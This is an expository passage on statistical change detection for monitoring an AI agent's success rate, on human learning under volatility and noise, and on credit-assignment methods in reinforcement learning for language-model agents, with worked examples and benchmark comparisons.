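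Suppose the booking agent's success rate may have dropped from 0.90 to 0.80. A failure has probability 0.20 if the drop has happened and 0.10 if it hasn't, so one failure doubles the odds of a drop. An engineer who had put the chance of a drop at 1 percent should now put it at about 2 percent. Each success multiplies the odds by $0.80/0.90 \approx 0.89$, so six successes in a row cancel the effect of the failure. Even a run of three failures is weak evidence, because an unchanged agent produces such a run by luck about once in 1,100 tasks.

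### Adding up the evidence

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. It began in factories in the 1920s and 1930s with Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement falls outside fixed limits. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) points out that such a chart uses only the latest measurement, so it can be very slow to reveal a small change. The chart works especially badly for an agent that scores 1 or 0, since it can only raise an alarm at every failure or at none.

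In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead, in a procedure called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Each task contributes the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds. In the booking example, a failure contributes $Z = \ln 2 \approx +0.69$ and a success contributes $Z = \ln(0.80/0.90) \approx -0.12$. The running total is

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n),$$

and the alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold. While the success rate is 0.90, the contributions average $-0.037$ per task, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 0.80, they average $+0.044$ and the total climbs.

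The reset at zero stops a good record from hiding a new decline. Without it, the total would be about $-37$ after 1,000 tasks at the old rate, and it would take more than 800 tasks of bad performance to bring the total back to zero.

Accumulating evidence over many observations can reveal a change too small to see in a plot. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a noisy measurement rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. A method that tracks the probability that a change has already happened detects this rise, but only after about 500 more observations.

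### The delay rule

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in 1971. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, his result for independent observations is

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_x p_1(x)\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average number of tasks between false alarms when nothing has changed, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of each outcome before and after the change. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the average evidence that one observation provides after the change. The delay is averaged over the random outcomes after the change, assuming the least favourable history before it. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the intuition that the alarm requires $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence and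 each observation provides $D$ units on average.

The logarithm comes from Lorden's proof, in which a new test starts at every task to check whether the change began there. Each test adds up the evidence from its starting point and raises an alarm at $\ln(1/\alpha)$. If nothing has changed, a given test has at most probability $\alpha$ of ever raising an alarm. Lorden proved that the average wait for the first false alarm from any of these tests is then at least $1/\alpha$. An engineer who wants at least $\gamma$ tasks between false alarms on average can therefore set $\alpha = 1/\gamma$, which makes the threshold $\ln\gamma$. CUSUM is equivalent to running all these tests together, because $W_n$ is the largest total from any starting point. Lorden also proved that no procedure can improve on this delay in the limit as false alarms become very rare.

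According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), raising the threshold increases the time between false alarms exponentially, but increases the delay in detecting a real change only in proportion to the threshold.

### A drop from 90 to 80 percent

For the booking agent,

$$D = 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} \approx 0.0444.$$

If the engineer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, the delay is $\ln(10{,}000)/0.0444 \approx 9.21/0.0444 \approx 207$ tasks. The table shows how the delay depends on the size of the drop and the accepted rate of false alarms.

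| Success rate before and after | Tasks per false alarm | Divergence $D$ | Delay in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.0444 | 156 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 0.0444 | 207 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 100,000 | 0.0444 | 259 |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 10,000 | 0.0122 | 753 |
| 0.90 to 0.60 | 10,000 | 0.3112 | 30 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 52 more tasks. Halving the size of the drop lengthens the delay much more, by a factor of 3.6.

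These figures are rough because the rule keeps only the leading term of the delay. In this example it overestimates the delay, because Lorden's $1/\alpha$ is only a lower bound on the average number of tasks between false alarms. With a threshold of 9.21, false alarms would occur about once every 370,000 tasks. Lowering the threshold to about 5.6 would give the intended rate of one per 10,000 and reduce the delay to about 110 tasks.

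Even 110 tasks is a long delay for an agent that makes ten comparable bookings a day on a site that changes every two weeks. The alarm would come about eleven days after a change, leaving about 30 bookings to find the cause before the site changes again. With the cautious threshold, the alarm would take about three weeks, and the site would probably have changed again by then.

### Watching one tool call

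The final score is a poor place to look for the change if one step is responsible for it. Suppose the agent makes one call to a payment tool in each task, and the failure rate of that call rises from 1 to 12 percent. Assume that a failed call always fails the task and that everything else goes right in 10 tasks out of 11. The overall success rate is then $0.99 \times 10/11 = 0.90$ before the change and $0.88 \times 10/11 = 0.80$ after it, exactly the same drop as before. But for the call itself,

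$$D = 0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.01} + 0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.99} \approx 0.1945,$$

and the delay is $9.21/0.1945 \approx 47$ tasks. Tuning the threshold as before reduces it to about 30, so watching the call is roughly four times as fast as watching the score by either calculation.

The difference arises because failed payment calls used to be rare. One failed call multiplies the odds of a change by 12, whereas a failed booking only doubles them, since most failed bookings had other causes. Once the engineer knows whether the payment call succeeded, the final score adds no evidence about the change, because the rest of the task works as it did before.

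However, the engineer has to know which call to watch, because a monitor on the flight-search tool would not detect a fault in the payment tool. If each of the agent's 20 steps makes one call, the engineer could watch all of them, but 20 monitors produce 20 times as many false alarms. To keep the total at one per 10,000 tasks, each monitor has to be limited to one per 200,000. By the first-order rule, this raises the delay from 47 tasks to 63, which is still much shorter than 207 tasks.

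This solution requires a log that marks every call as a success or a failure, and a reliable estimate of each call's normal failure rate. If a hotel tool starts returning last month's prices without an error message, every call still looks successful and the fault appears only in the final score. Also, an alarm on one call doesn't show whether the tool has changed or the agent is using it differently.

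### Why real detectors are slower

The calculation assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. Suppose an airline's site goes down for an hour and 14 bookings fail in a row. Each failure adds 0.69, which takes the total from zero past 9.21 and sets off an alarm, although the site will soon be back to normal. If failures were independent, 14 in a row would have a probability of $10^{-14}$, but one outage can cause them all. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe later work by Tze Leung Lai that extends the lower limit on delay to dependent observations, provided that the average evidence per observation settles to a fixed value.

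The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows both success rates. Lorden also considered the case where the size of the drop is unknown, using for each possible starting point the size that best fits the observations since then. To first order, the delay is still $\ln\gamma$ divided by the divergence of the change that actually occurred.

Telling a real change from bad luck is harder when the observations are complicated and nobody knows their probabilities. Itkin studied how quickly a monitor can notice that a language model has begun to hallucinate, that is, to write things its source material doesn't support. The monitor read 33 measurements per token, and Itkin tested it on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The estimated divergence was about 3.5 per token, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the theoretical delay is $\ln 100/3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens.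 The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to notice the hallucinations they caught, but they missed more than two thirds. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's learned score, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. The 1.3-token figure is also uncertain, because the divergence estimate assumed independent, normally distributed measurements, and a detector built on the same assumption took 41 tokens. The delay rule is therefore a better guide to what is possible than to how a particular monitor will perform.

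Some learning algorithms have built-in change detectors. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) describes one that detects changes from the states and rewards the agent observes. *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a substitute signal for when the reward is missing or late.

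### How far back to average when the rate drifts

If the success rate changes gradually, there is no single moment of change to detect. The engineer instead estimates the current rate by averaging the results of recent tasks, and has to choose how many to include. With only a few tasks, the estimate depends heavily on luck, but going further back adds tasks from when the rate was different.

Suppose the success rate is near $p = 0.8$ and moves steadily by $\delta = 0.001$ per task. Averaging $n$ tasks gives a chance variance of $p(1-p)/n = 0.16/n$. The tasks in the window are on average about $n/2$ tasks old, so the estimate lags behind the current rate by about $\delta n/2$. The mean squared error is the chance variance plus the square of the lag:

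$$E(n) = \frac{0.16}{n} + \frac{\delta^2 n^2}{4}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{0.16}{n^2} + \frac{\delta^2 n}{2} = 0, \qquad n^3 = \frac{0.32}{\delta^2} = 320{,}000, \qquad n \approx 68.$$

| Window in tasks | Chance error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 1.0 point | 9.0 points |
| 68 | 4.9 points | 3.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 10.0 points | 10.4 points |

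Even with the best window, the estimate is typically off by about 6 percentage points. The rate moves by 6.8 points over the 68 tasks in that window, so the error is nearly as large as the change the engineer is trying to follow. Including more tasks doesn't help, because they would be older than the ones already in the window. Slower drift reduces the error, but less than proportionally. If the rate moves one eighth as fast, the best window is four times as long and the error is halved.

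The engineer could fit a straight line through the results instead of averaging them. Fitting a line removes the lag if the drift is steady, but the estimate at the end of the line has about four times the chance variance of a simple average of the same results. The line needs roughly 200 tasks to match the 68-task average, and the drift has to stay steady throughout.

### How people adjust to changing odds

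People who learn from experience also have to decide how much weight to give recent outcomes. Psychologists often describe their learning with a rule like the critic's update, in which each outcome moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way towards that outcome. The higher the learning rate, the faster old outcomes lose influence. A rate of about 0.03 gives roughly the same chance error and lag as a 68-task window, while a rate of 0.5 gives the same chance error and lag as a window of only three outcomes.

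*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people raise this rate when conditions change more often. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. The screen showed the reward for each colour if it was correct, but participants had to learn the odds from experience. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80 percent blue and 80 percent green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first.

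Participants had higher learning rates in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. The researchers also gave the task to a Bayesian learner, a program that uses probability theory to estimate both the odds and how fast they are changing. In each phase, its learning rate was within one standard error of the human average. Behrens and colleagues report that the program predicted 87 percent of participants' choices without a learning rate fitted to them. Models with fitted learning rates predicted 85 percent with one rate per person and 86 percent with a separate rate for each phase. These results are good evidence that people adjust their learning rates, but the small differences in prediction are weaker evidence that they do it in the same way as the program.

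The program also shows that even an efficient learner can stay uncertain for dozens of trials after a large change. By the end of the stable phase, it had a confident estimate that blue was correct 75 percent of the time. The rate then fell to 20 percent, a far larger change than any in the booking example. Fifteen trials later, the program still assigned a considerable probability to no change, and its estimate became confident again only after 25 more trials. The delay rule gives about 14 trials for a detector that is given both rates in advance and makes one false alarm in 10,000 trials, whereas the program also had to estimate the new rate.

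Another experiment, in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, found average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. However, *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* describes the experimental evidence as equivocal, because some studies have found lower learning rates in more volatile conditions.

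### Noise calls for the opposite response

Outcomes can be hard to predict because conditions keep changing or because each outcome depends heavily on luck. Researchers call the first of these volatility and the second noise or stochasticity. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, begin with a standard formula for the best learning rate when the true value drifts at random and the observations are noisy:

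$$\alpha = \frac{w + v}{w + v + s}.$$

Here $w$ is the learner's uncertainty about the true value after the previous outcome, $v$ is the volatility and $s$ is the noise, all expressed as variances. With $w = 1$, $v = 1$ and $s = 2$, the learning rate is 0.5. If volatility rises to 4, the learning rate should rise to 0.71, because old outcomes are less relevant. If noise rises to 8 instead, the learning rate should fall to 0.2, because each new outcome is less informative.

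Volatility and noise both make outcomes more variable, but volatility is drift in the true value, so it tends to make neighbouring outcomes alike, whereas noise makes them less alike. Suppose the booking agent fails 10 times in 50 tasks. Luck is a good explanation if the failures are scattered throughout, but a change is more likely if eight of them fall in the last 15 tasks. The overall success rate is 80 percent in both cases, so a report that gives only that rate leaves out the evidence needed to distinguish them.

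A learner that mistakes noise for change overreacts. If an airline's bookings succeed at a constant rate of 80 percent, a learner with $\alpha = 0.5$ cuts its estimate from 0.80 to 0.40 after one failure. Its estimates are typically off by about 23 percentage points, and it may abandon a good airline for a worse one. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the same failure lowers the estimate only to about 0.78, and the typical error is about 5 points.

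A learner that mistakes change for noise adapts too slowly. If the airline's success rate suddenly falls from 0.80 to 0.40, a learner with $\alpha = 0.03$ will still estimate it at about 0.70 on average after ten more bookings, and will need about 23 bookings to get halfway to 0.40. A learner with $\alpha = 0.5$ gets halfway after one booking on average.

Piray and Daw show by simulation that these mistakes can arise when a learner can't consider either noise or change as a cause of surprising outcomes. When they removed their model's ability to estimate noise, it treated all surprising outcomes as signs of change, so its learning rate rose when outcomes became noisier, although it should have fallen. Removing the ability to estimate volatility had the opposite effect. Experiments that vary volatility but not noise, such as that of Behrens and colleagues, therefore can't distinguish a person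 who is very sensitive to change from one who fails to recognise noise, since either might learn too fast.

### Where people confuse noise with change

In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) varied both volatility and noise. Seventy people chose between two shapes in six blocks of 60 trials, learning how much money each shape tended to win and lose. Some blocks had high volatility and low noise, and others had the reverse. The amounts covered a similar range in both kinds of block, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes.

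The participants chose the better shape on 71 percent of trials. They correctly used higher learning rates when volatility was high, but overall they did not lower them when noise was high. When volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster, when it should have made them learn more slowly. Pulcu and Browning reproduced this pattern with a Bayesian program by making its estimates of noise and volatility coarser, but not by removing either estimate. They conclude that people track noise, but so imprecisely that they often mistake it for change.

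Other experiments give a better picture of human ability. In two large experiments reported by Piray and Daw in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility* (2024), people distinguished volatility from noise by observation alone. For the preprint *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026), Fang and Piray repeated the test online with 2,532 people. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements supplied the volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course supplied the noise. Each participant played four blocks, one for each combination of high and low volatility and noise. The researchers measured the learning rate as how far a person moved the bucket relative to how far the last bag had missed it.

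On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. But Fang and Piray identified 349 participants who learned faster when the wind grew stronger, mistaking noise for change, and another 315 who learned more slowly when the bird moved more, mistaking change for noise. Only 526 responded clearly and correctly to both, and the remaining 1,342 did not meet the criteria for any group. Each person played only four blocks, so chance may explain some of these classifications.

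In a second experiment, 723 people guessed which side of a beach a hidden animal was on. Each guess was either right or wrong, which is closer to the booking agent's success-or-failure score. The animal sometimes switched sides, and waves sometimes moved the evidence to the wrong side. People again learned faster with more switching and slower with more waves, whether they were seeking rewards or avoiding losses. These learning rates came from a model fitted to each person's choices, so they are less direct than the bucket measurements.

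Fang and Piray's participants may have handled noise better than Pulcu and Browning's because they were told in advance that the animal could move and that wind or waves could separately displace what they saw. Pulcu and Browning's participants were given no such explanation, and they had to follow wins and losses at the same time. Earlier studies that Pulcu and Browning review found that people respond correctly to noise when the task signals its level or when the noise is much smaller than the real changes. An engineer reading a list of successes and failures usually isn't told the noise level, and the noise usually isn't much smaller than the real changes.

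## How does a learning system decide which actions earned a reward?

Episode-level credit assignment, which GRPO uses, gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, while step-level credit assignment gives each action its own. *From Reasoning to Agentic* counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for dividing rewards among a language model's actions. Finer credit can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs, but every method for assigning it depends on something staying the same.

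### Right on average, but noisy

Suppose an agent picks A or B at random at each of 20 steps. Only step 3 affects the outcome. The task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent picks A there and 0.2 if it picks B. Half of all attempts succeed, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of about $+1$ and each failure about $-1$.

Option A at step 12 has no effect on the result, so on average it appears in as many successes as failures and the pushes it receives cancel. Option A at step 3 receives an average push of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = +0.6$, and option B receives $-0.6$. With enough attempts, episode-level credit therefore strengthens the right action at the right step without searching for that step.

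In a small batch the cancellation is incomplete. After $N$ attempts, about $N/2$ have taken each option at step 12. The success rate of each half has a chance variance of $0.25/(N/2) = 0.5/N$, so the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{N} + \frac{0.5}{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 16 attempts, the standard deviation of the difference at an irrelevant step is 0.25. The largest chance difference among the 19 irrelevant steps, in either direction, is typically about 2.1 standard deviations, or about 0.5. That is close to the true difference of 0.6 at step 3, and the measured difference at step 3 is itself typically off by 0.2. By a normal approximation, an irrelevant step looks more important than step 3 in about two batches out of five. With 100 attempts, the largest chance difference shrinks to about 0.2, and step 3 stands out clearly.

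Longer tasks make the noise worse. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, the total variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions that share a baseline, so a task with 100 actions has about ten times the typical error of a task with one. Real agents in one software-engineering setup that the survey cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

### When the important step moves every 50 attempts

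Later batches can correct a mistaken update only if the same step still matters. Suppose the environment changes every 50 attempts, so that step 3 matters for the first 50, step 11 for the next 50, and so on. As long as the agent chooses at random, its success rate stays at one half, so monitoring the final score would not reveal the changes. The table shows what an algorithm finds if it pools all the attempts so far.

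| Attempts pooled | Difference at the step that matters now | Largest chance difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Beyond 50 attempts, more data makes the answer less clear. The real difference shrinks as $1/N$, because the important step had no effect in the older attempts, while differences due to chance shrink only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 100 attempts, steps 3 and 11 show the same difference, so you can't tell from the pooled record which of them matters now. If step 3 had stayed important but its two options had swapped roles after 50 attempts, the differences in the two halves of the record would cancel and step 3 would look irrelevant.

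A learner given the exact time of each change could discard the older attempts, but it would never have more than 50 to work with. With 50 attempts, chance alone can produce differences in success rate of about 30 percentage points, so a choice with a smaller effect is hard to distinguish from luck. Detecting a 10-point effect takes more than 440 attempts, which the learner could collect if the environment were stationary.

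### Learned critics

A critic can remove much of this noise by estimating the value $V(s)$ of each situation. In the 20-step example, the correct value is 0.5 until step 3, then 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the agent's choice. The bracketed term in the critic's update rule, $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, can also be used to judge an action, since it adds the immediate reward to the change in value after the action.

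Picking A at step 3 gives $\delta_3 = 0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$, whether or not the attempt later succeeds. At the other steps before the end, $\delta_t = 0$. The remaining luck affects only step 20. If the agent picked A at step 3, $\delta_{20}$ is $+0.2$ after a success and $-0.8$ after a failure, which average to zero over many attempts.

Few critics are this accurate, so algorithms often rely partly on the estimates and partly on the actual result. Generalized advantage estimation, which PPO commonly uses, sets the balance with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

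$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, an action's credit depends entirely on the critic's estimates just before and after it. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the estimate before the action. The credit then depends again on luck throughout the attempt, but a bad critic can do less harm.

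A critic for a language-model agent must reduce thousands of tokens to one reliable number. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, PPO with a critic reached 54.4 percent success with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while GRPO reached 72.8 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO reached 80.4 percent and GRPO 77.6 percent. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* quotes these figures from earlier work. A critic's estimates remain correct only while both the environment and the policy that will finish the task behave as they did in the attempts the critic learned from.

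### Trying the rest of the task again

An algorithm can also measure the value of a situation directly by returning to it, running the task to the end several times and averaging the results. VinePPO does this for mathematics by giving the model the first part of its own solution and having it complete the rest. With 25 continuations from a point where the success rate is near one half, the average is typically off by about 0.1. Assessing every step of a 20-step solution this way takes 500 continuations. To save work, a related method called SPO measures values only where the reasoning passes from one part of the problem to another.

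The current policy produces the continuations, so the estimates stay up to date as long as the algorithm generates new continuations after each update. This method requires an environment that can return to its earlier state and then respond as it would have in the original attempt. Returning to the middle of a proof is easy, but a live booking site may have sold the seat in the meantime.

A process reward model avoids most of this computation by learning to predict a score for each step. Math-Shepherd, an early example, produced its training labels by running continuations from each step and marking the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Once the model is trained, scoring a step takes one pass through it instead of 25 continuations. However, the labels record how well one policy could finish from each step at one time, so the scores still reflect that policy and that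 environment after both have changed.

How an algorithm combines the step scores also matters. Suppose a booking has 19 sensible steps scored 0.9 and one wrong passport number scored 0.1. Its scores total 17.2, while a correct booking with ten steps scored 0.9 each totals only 9.0. An agent trained on the sum could learn to add safe, useless steps. PURE, a method from 2025, instead uses the lowest score from each point onward, which is 0.1 for the failed booking and 0.9 for the correct one.

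### Comparing attempts that reach the same page

Attempts in a GRPO group often pass through the same situation, and an algorithm can compare what they did there without running anything again. GiGPO, also from 2025, groups all steps at which the agent saw the same observation. Suppose six of eight booking attempts reach the same fare page. Three choose a direct flight and two of those succeed, while the three that choose a tight connection all fail. Within this group, each success has an advantage of about $+1.41$ and each failure about $-0.71$. The direct-flight choices average $+0.71$ and the tight-connection choices $-0.71$. Attempts that went wrong before reaching the page no longer affect the comparison.

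The comparison treats attempts that reach the same page as being in the same situation, which is false if one of them has already spent most of the budget on a hotel. It also requires the site to respond the same way to all six attempts. With only six attempts, step-level credit can be noisier than the episode-level credit it replaces.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes a method, GACA, that mixes the two kinds of credit in proportions that vary by step. It measures how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy and divides this by the average for the attempt, which gives a score $c_t$. The weight on step-level credit is

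$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1).$$

Step-level credit makes up 75 percent of the credit for a response of average surprise, and all of it for a response at least twice as surprising. The idea is that a surprising response probably marks a decision the agent could easily have made differently. In a check on 64 situations from ALFWorld, two newly sampled responses led to different actions 17.9 percent of the time in the more surprising situations and 10.4 percent in the less surprising ones.

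The same work tested the parts of the method on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 85.9 percent with episode-level credit alone, 84.6 percent with step-level credit alone, 93.1 percent with the best fixed mixture, and 96.9 percent with GACA. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5 percent, so it matters which steps get the finer credit. GACA's 3.8-point lead over the best fixed mixture is less certain, because the reported spread comes from repeated evaluations of a trained model and leaves out variation between training runs.

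### Reasoning backwards from success

Hindsight methods start from the result and ask how much more often an action occurs in successful attempts than in attempts generally. For an action $a$ in situation $s$, the hindsight ratio is

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule. In the 20-step example, the agent picks A at step 3 half the time, but 80 percent of successful attempts contain that choice, so A's ratio is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. The ratio for B is 0.4, and both options at every irrelevant step have a ratio of 1.

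The hard part is estimating the numerator of the first fraction, because an agent that writes its actions in words has an enormous number of possible actions. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adds the successful outcome to the prompt of the agent's own language model and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. It then divides each probability by the average over the whole attempt, which substitutes for $\pi(a \mid s)$. Computing the probabilities took about 8.3 percent of the training time.

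With that substitute, HCAPO's ratio can differ from the one in the formula. Pressing "Next" on a form may have a probability near 1 with or without knowledge of the outcome. Its true ratio is then 1, but HCAPO compares it with less predictable actions elsewhere in the attempt and gives it a ratio above 1. The method also depends on the model's general knowledge of how such tasks succeed still fitting the environment. If the checkout page is redesigned, the model could give high credit to the old sequence of clicks.

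Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, assume that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state $s'$, so they don't need to query the model. The chance of success after the action is then the chance of success from $s'$, which they write $\Phi(s')$. An action's credit is $\log\Phi(s') - \log\Phi(s)$, which is about $+0.47$ for A at step 3 and $-0.92$ for B. To estimate $\Phi$, they merge identical states from eight attempts into one graph. Each state's value is 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the agent moved to each one. The factor of 0.95 makes detours less valuable, since a state ten steps from certain success gets a value of only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

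When Zhu and colleagues valued each state by its best successor instead of the average over its successors, success on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7 to 90.1 percent. Their derivation also assumes that the chance of success depends only on the current state, not on the history or the time remaining. A live payment page violates the assumption about transitions too, because the same click can lead to either a confirmation or an error.

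### What the benchmark scores can support

The next table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

| Method and comparison | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as quoted for HCAPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, as quoted for HCAPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
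| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO, as reported for GraphHCA | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO, as reported for GraphHCA | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

Methods that assign finer-grained credit outperform GRPO in every comparison, often by more than ten points. How these methods rank against each other is much less certain. With 7-billion-parameter models, HCAPO leads GiGPO by 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop, less than the variation among HCAPO's three training runs. Baselines also differ between papers. The GraphHCA paper reports a GRPO score of 75.4 on WebShop with the larger model, which is higher than HCAPO's own score, so differences in training setup can matter as much as the method of assigning credit.

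GACA has the highest score in three of the four columns, but it had advantages the others lacked. Its ALFWorld score with the smaller model comes from a single training run, and the researchers picked the checkpoint that scored best on the same evaluation they report. That checkpoint came after 275 updates. The GraphHCA runs lasted 150 updates, and at that point GACA scored 92.2 percent, below GraphHCA's 95.7.

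ALFWorld and WebShop are also stationary, since the rooms and the store follow the same rules throughout training. The scores therefore can't show which method would work best if the rules changed. Critics and process reward models carry over estimates from earlier batches, so they are more exposed to change than GiGPO, GACA and GraphHCA. Those three compute credit afresh from each batch and mainly need the site to stay the same while the agent collects that batch. But if a checkout page changed after the fourth of eight attempts, GraphHCA would merge the visits before and after the change. If half the attempts from a state succeeded on the old page and none did on the new one, the state would get a success rate of about 25 percent, which is wrong for both pages.

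### Credit for searches

Search agents rarely see exactly the same page twice, so comparing their attempts requires a looser match. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes summaries as it works and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. If the attempt succeeds, the cited turns get extra credit. The algorithm then checks the citations against other attempts at the same question, treating two searches as matching if they retrieve largely the same documents.

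If at least two successful attempts cite a matching search and no failed attempt does, the credit rises further. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the extra credit disappears. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, the penalty grows. These rules assume that turns contribute independently to the result and that the search engine returns the same documents to every attempt. They would give the wrong credit to two searches that are useless alone but answer the question together.

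Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. Qwen3-32B trained with the method answered 47.0 percent correctly, compared with 33.3 percent with GRPO and 41.4 percent with the best competing method. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 40.6, 27.7 and 32.1 percent. The test set has only 83 questions, so the leads over the best competing method are about five and seven questions. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 34.9 percent for the larger model and 26.5 percent for the smaller one, which learned to keep searching without committing to an answer.

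Finer credit assignment does not always help. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a Gemma model scored 23.4 percent before this training, 13.3 after training with GiGPO, 34.3 with GRPO and 39.2 with Self-Credit. Yin and colleagues trained these agents with a fixed collection of pages but tested them with live web search, so GAIA was not a strictly stationary test. Because they did not measure how the web changed, the result can't show whether change contributed to GiGPO's failure.

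### Estimates that describe an older agent

A critic that lags behind an improving policy can rank two actions in the wrong order. In the earlier example, the agent can search with tool A or tool B, and B leads to forms that the agent used to mistype. The old policy succeeded 50 percent of the time after choosing A and 30 percent after B. Once the agent has learned to fill in forms, it succeeds 60 percent of the time after A and 80 percent after B. A critic fitted to the old attempts still assigns A a value 0.2 higher than B, although B is now better by 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, that critic pushes the agent towards A, the worse tool, even in attempts where B succeeds.

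An outdated critic does much less damage if it supplies only the baseline, as it does when $\lambda = 1$. Suppose its estimate before the choice is 0.4, the old average for an agent that used each tool half the time. The average advantage is then $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$ for A and $0.8 - 0.4 = +0.4$ for B. Both numbers are too high, but B still leads by 0.2. In general, a baseline $b(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action adds nothing to the average update, because

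$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A bad baseline still adds noise, so the agent needs more attempts.

Process reward models don't have this protection, since their scores are part of what the agent learns to maximise. If the labels came from continuations by the old policy, choosing tool B still earns a low score after B has become the better tool. The new policy also reaches pages that the old one rarely or never visited, and the model's scores for those pages are unreliable. Engineers can refit the model on recent attempts, but that takes time and data, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

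Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the much larger Qwen3-32B's judgements of an agent's progress on a fixed set of recorded attempts. The small model got better at judging such recordings, but in reinforcement learning its judgements made training unstable when used as a reward and brought no lasting gain when used as advice. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the recorded attempts and those of the changing policy. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the mismatch as the cause, because the imitation training may have altered the model in other ways.

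### Training the policy and the reward together

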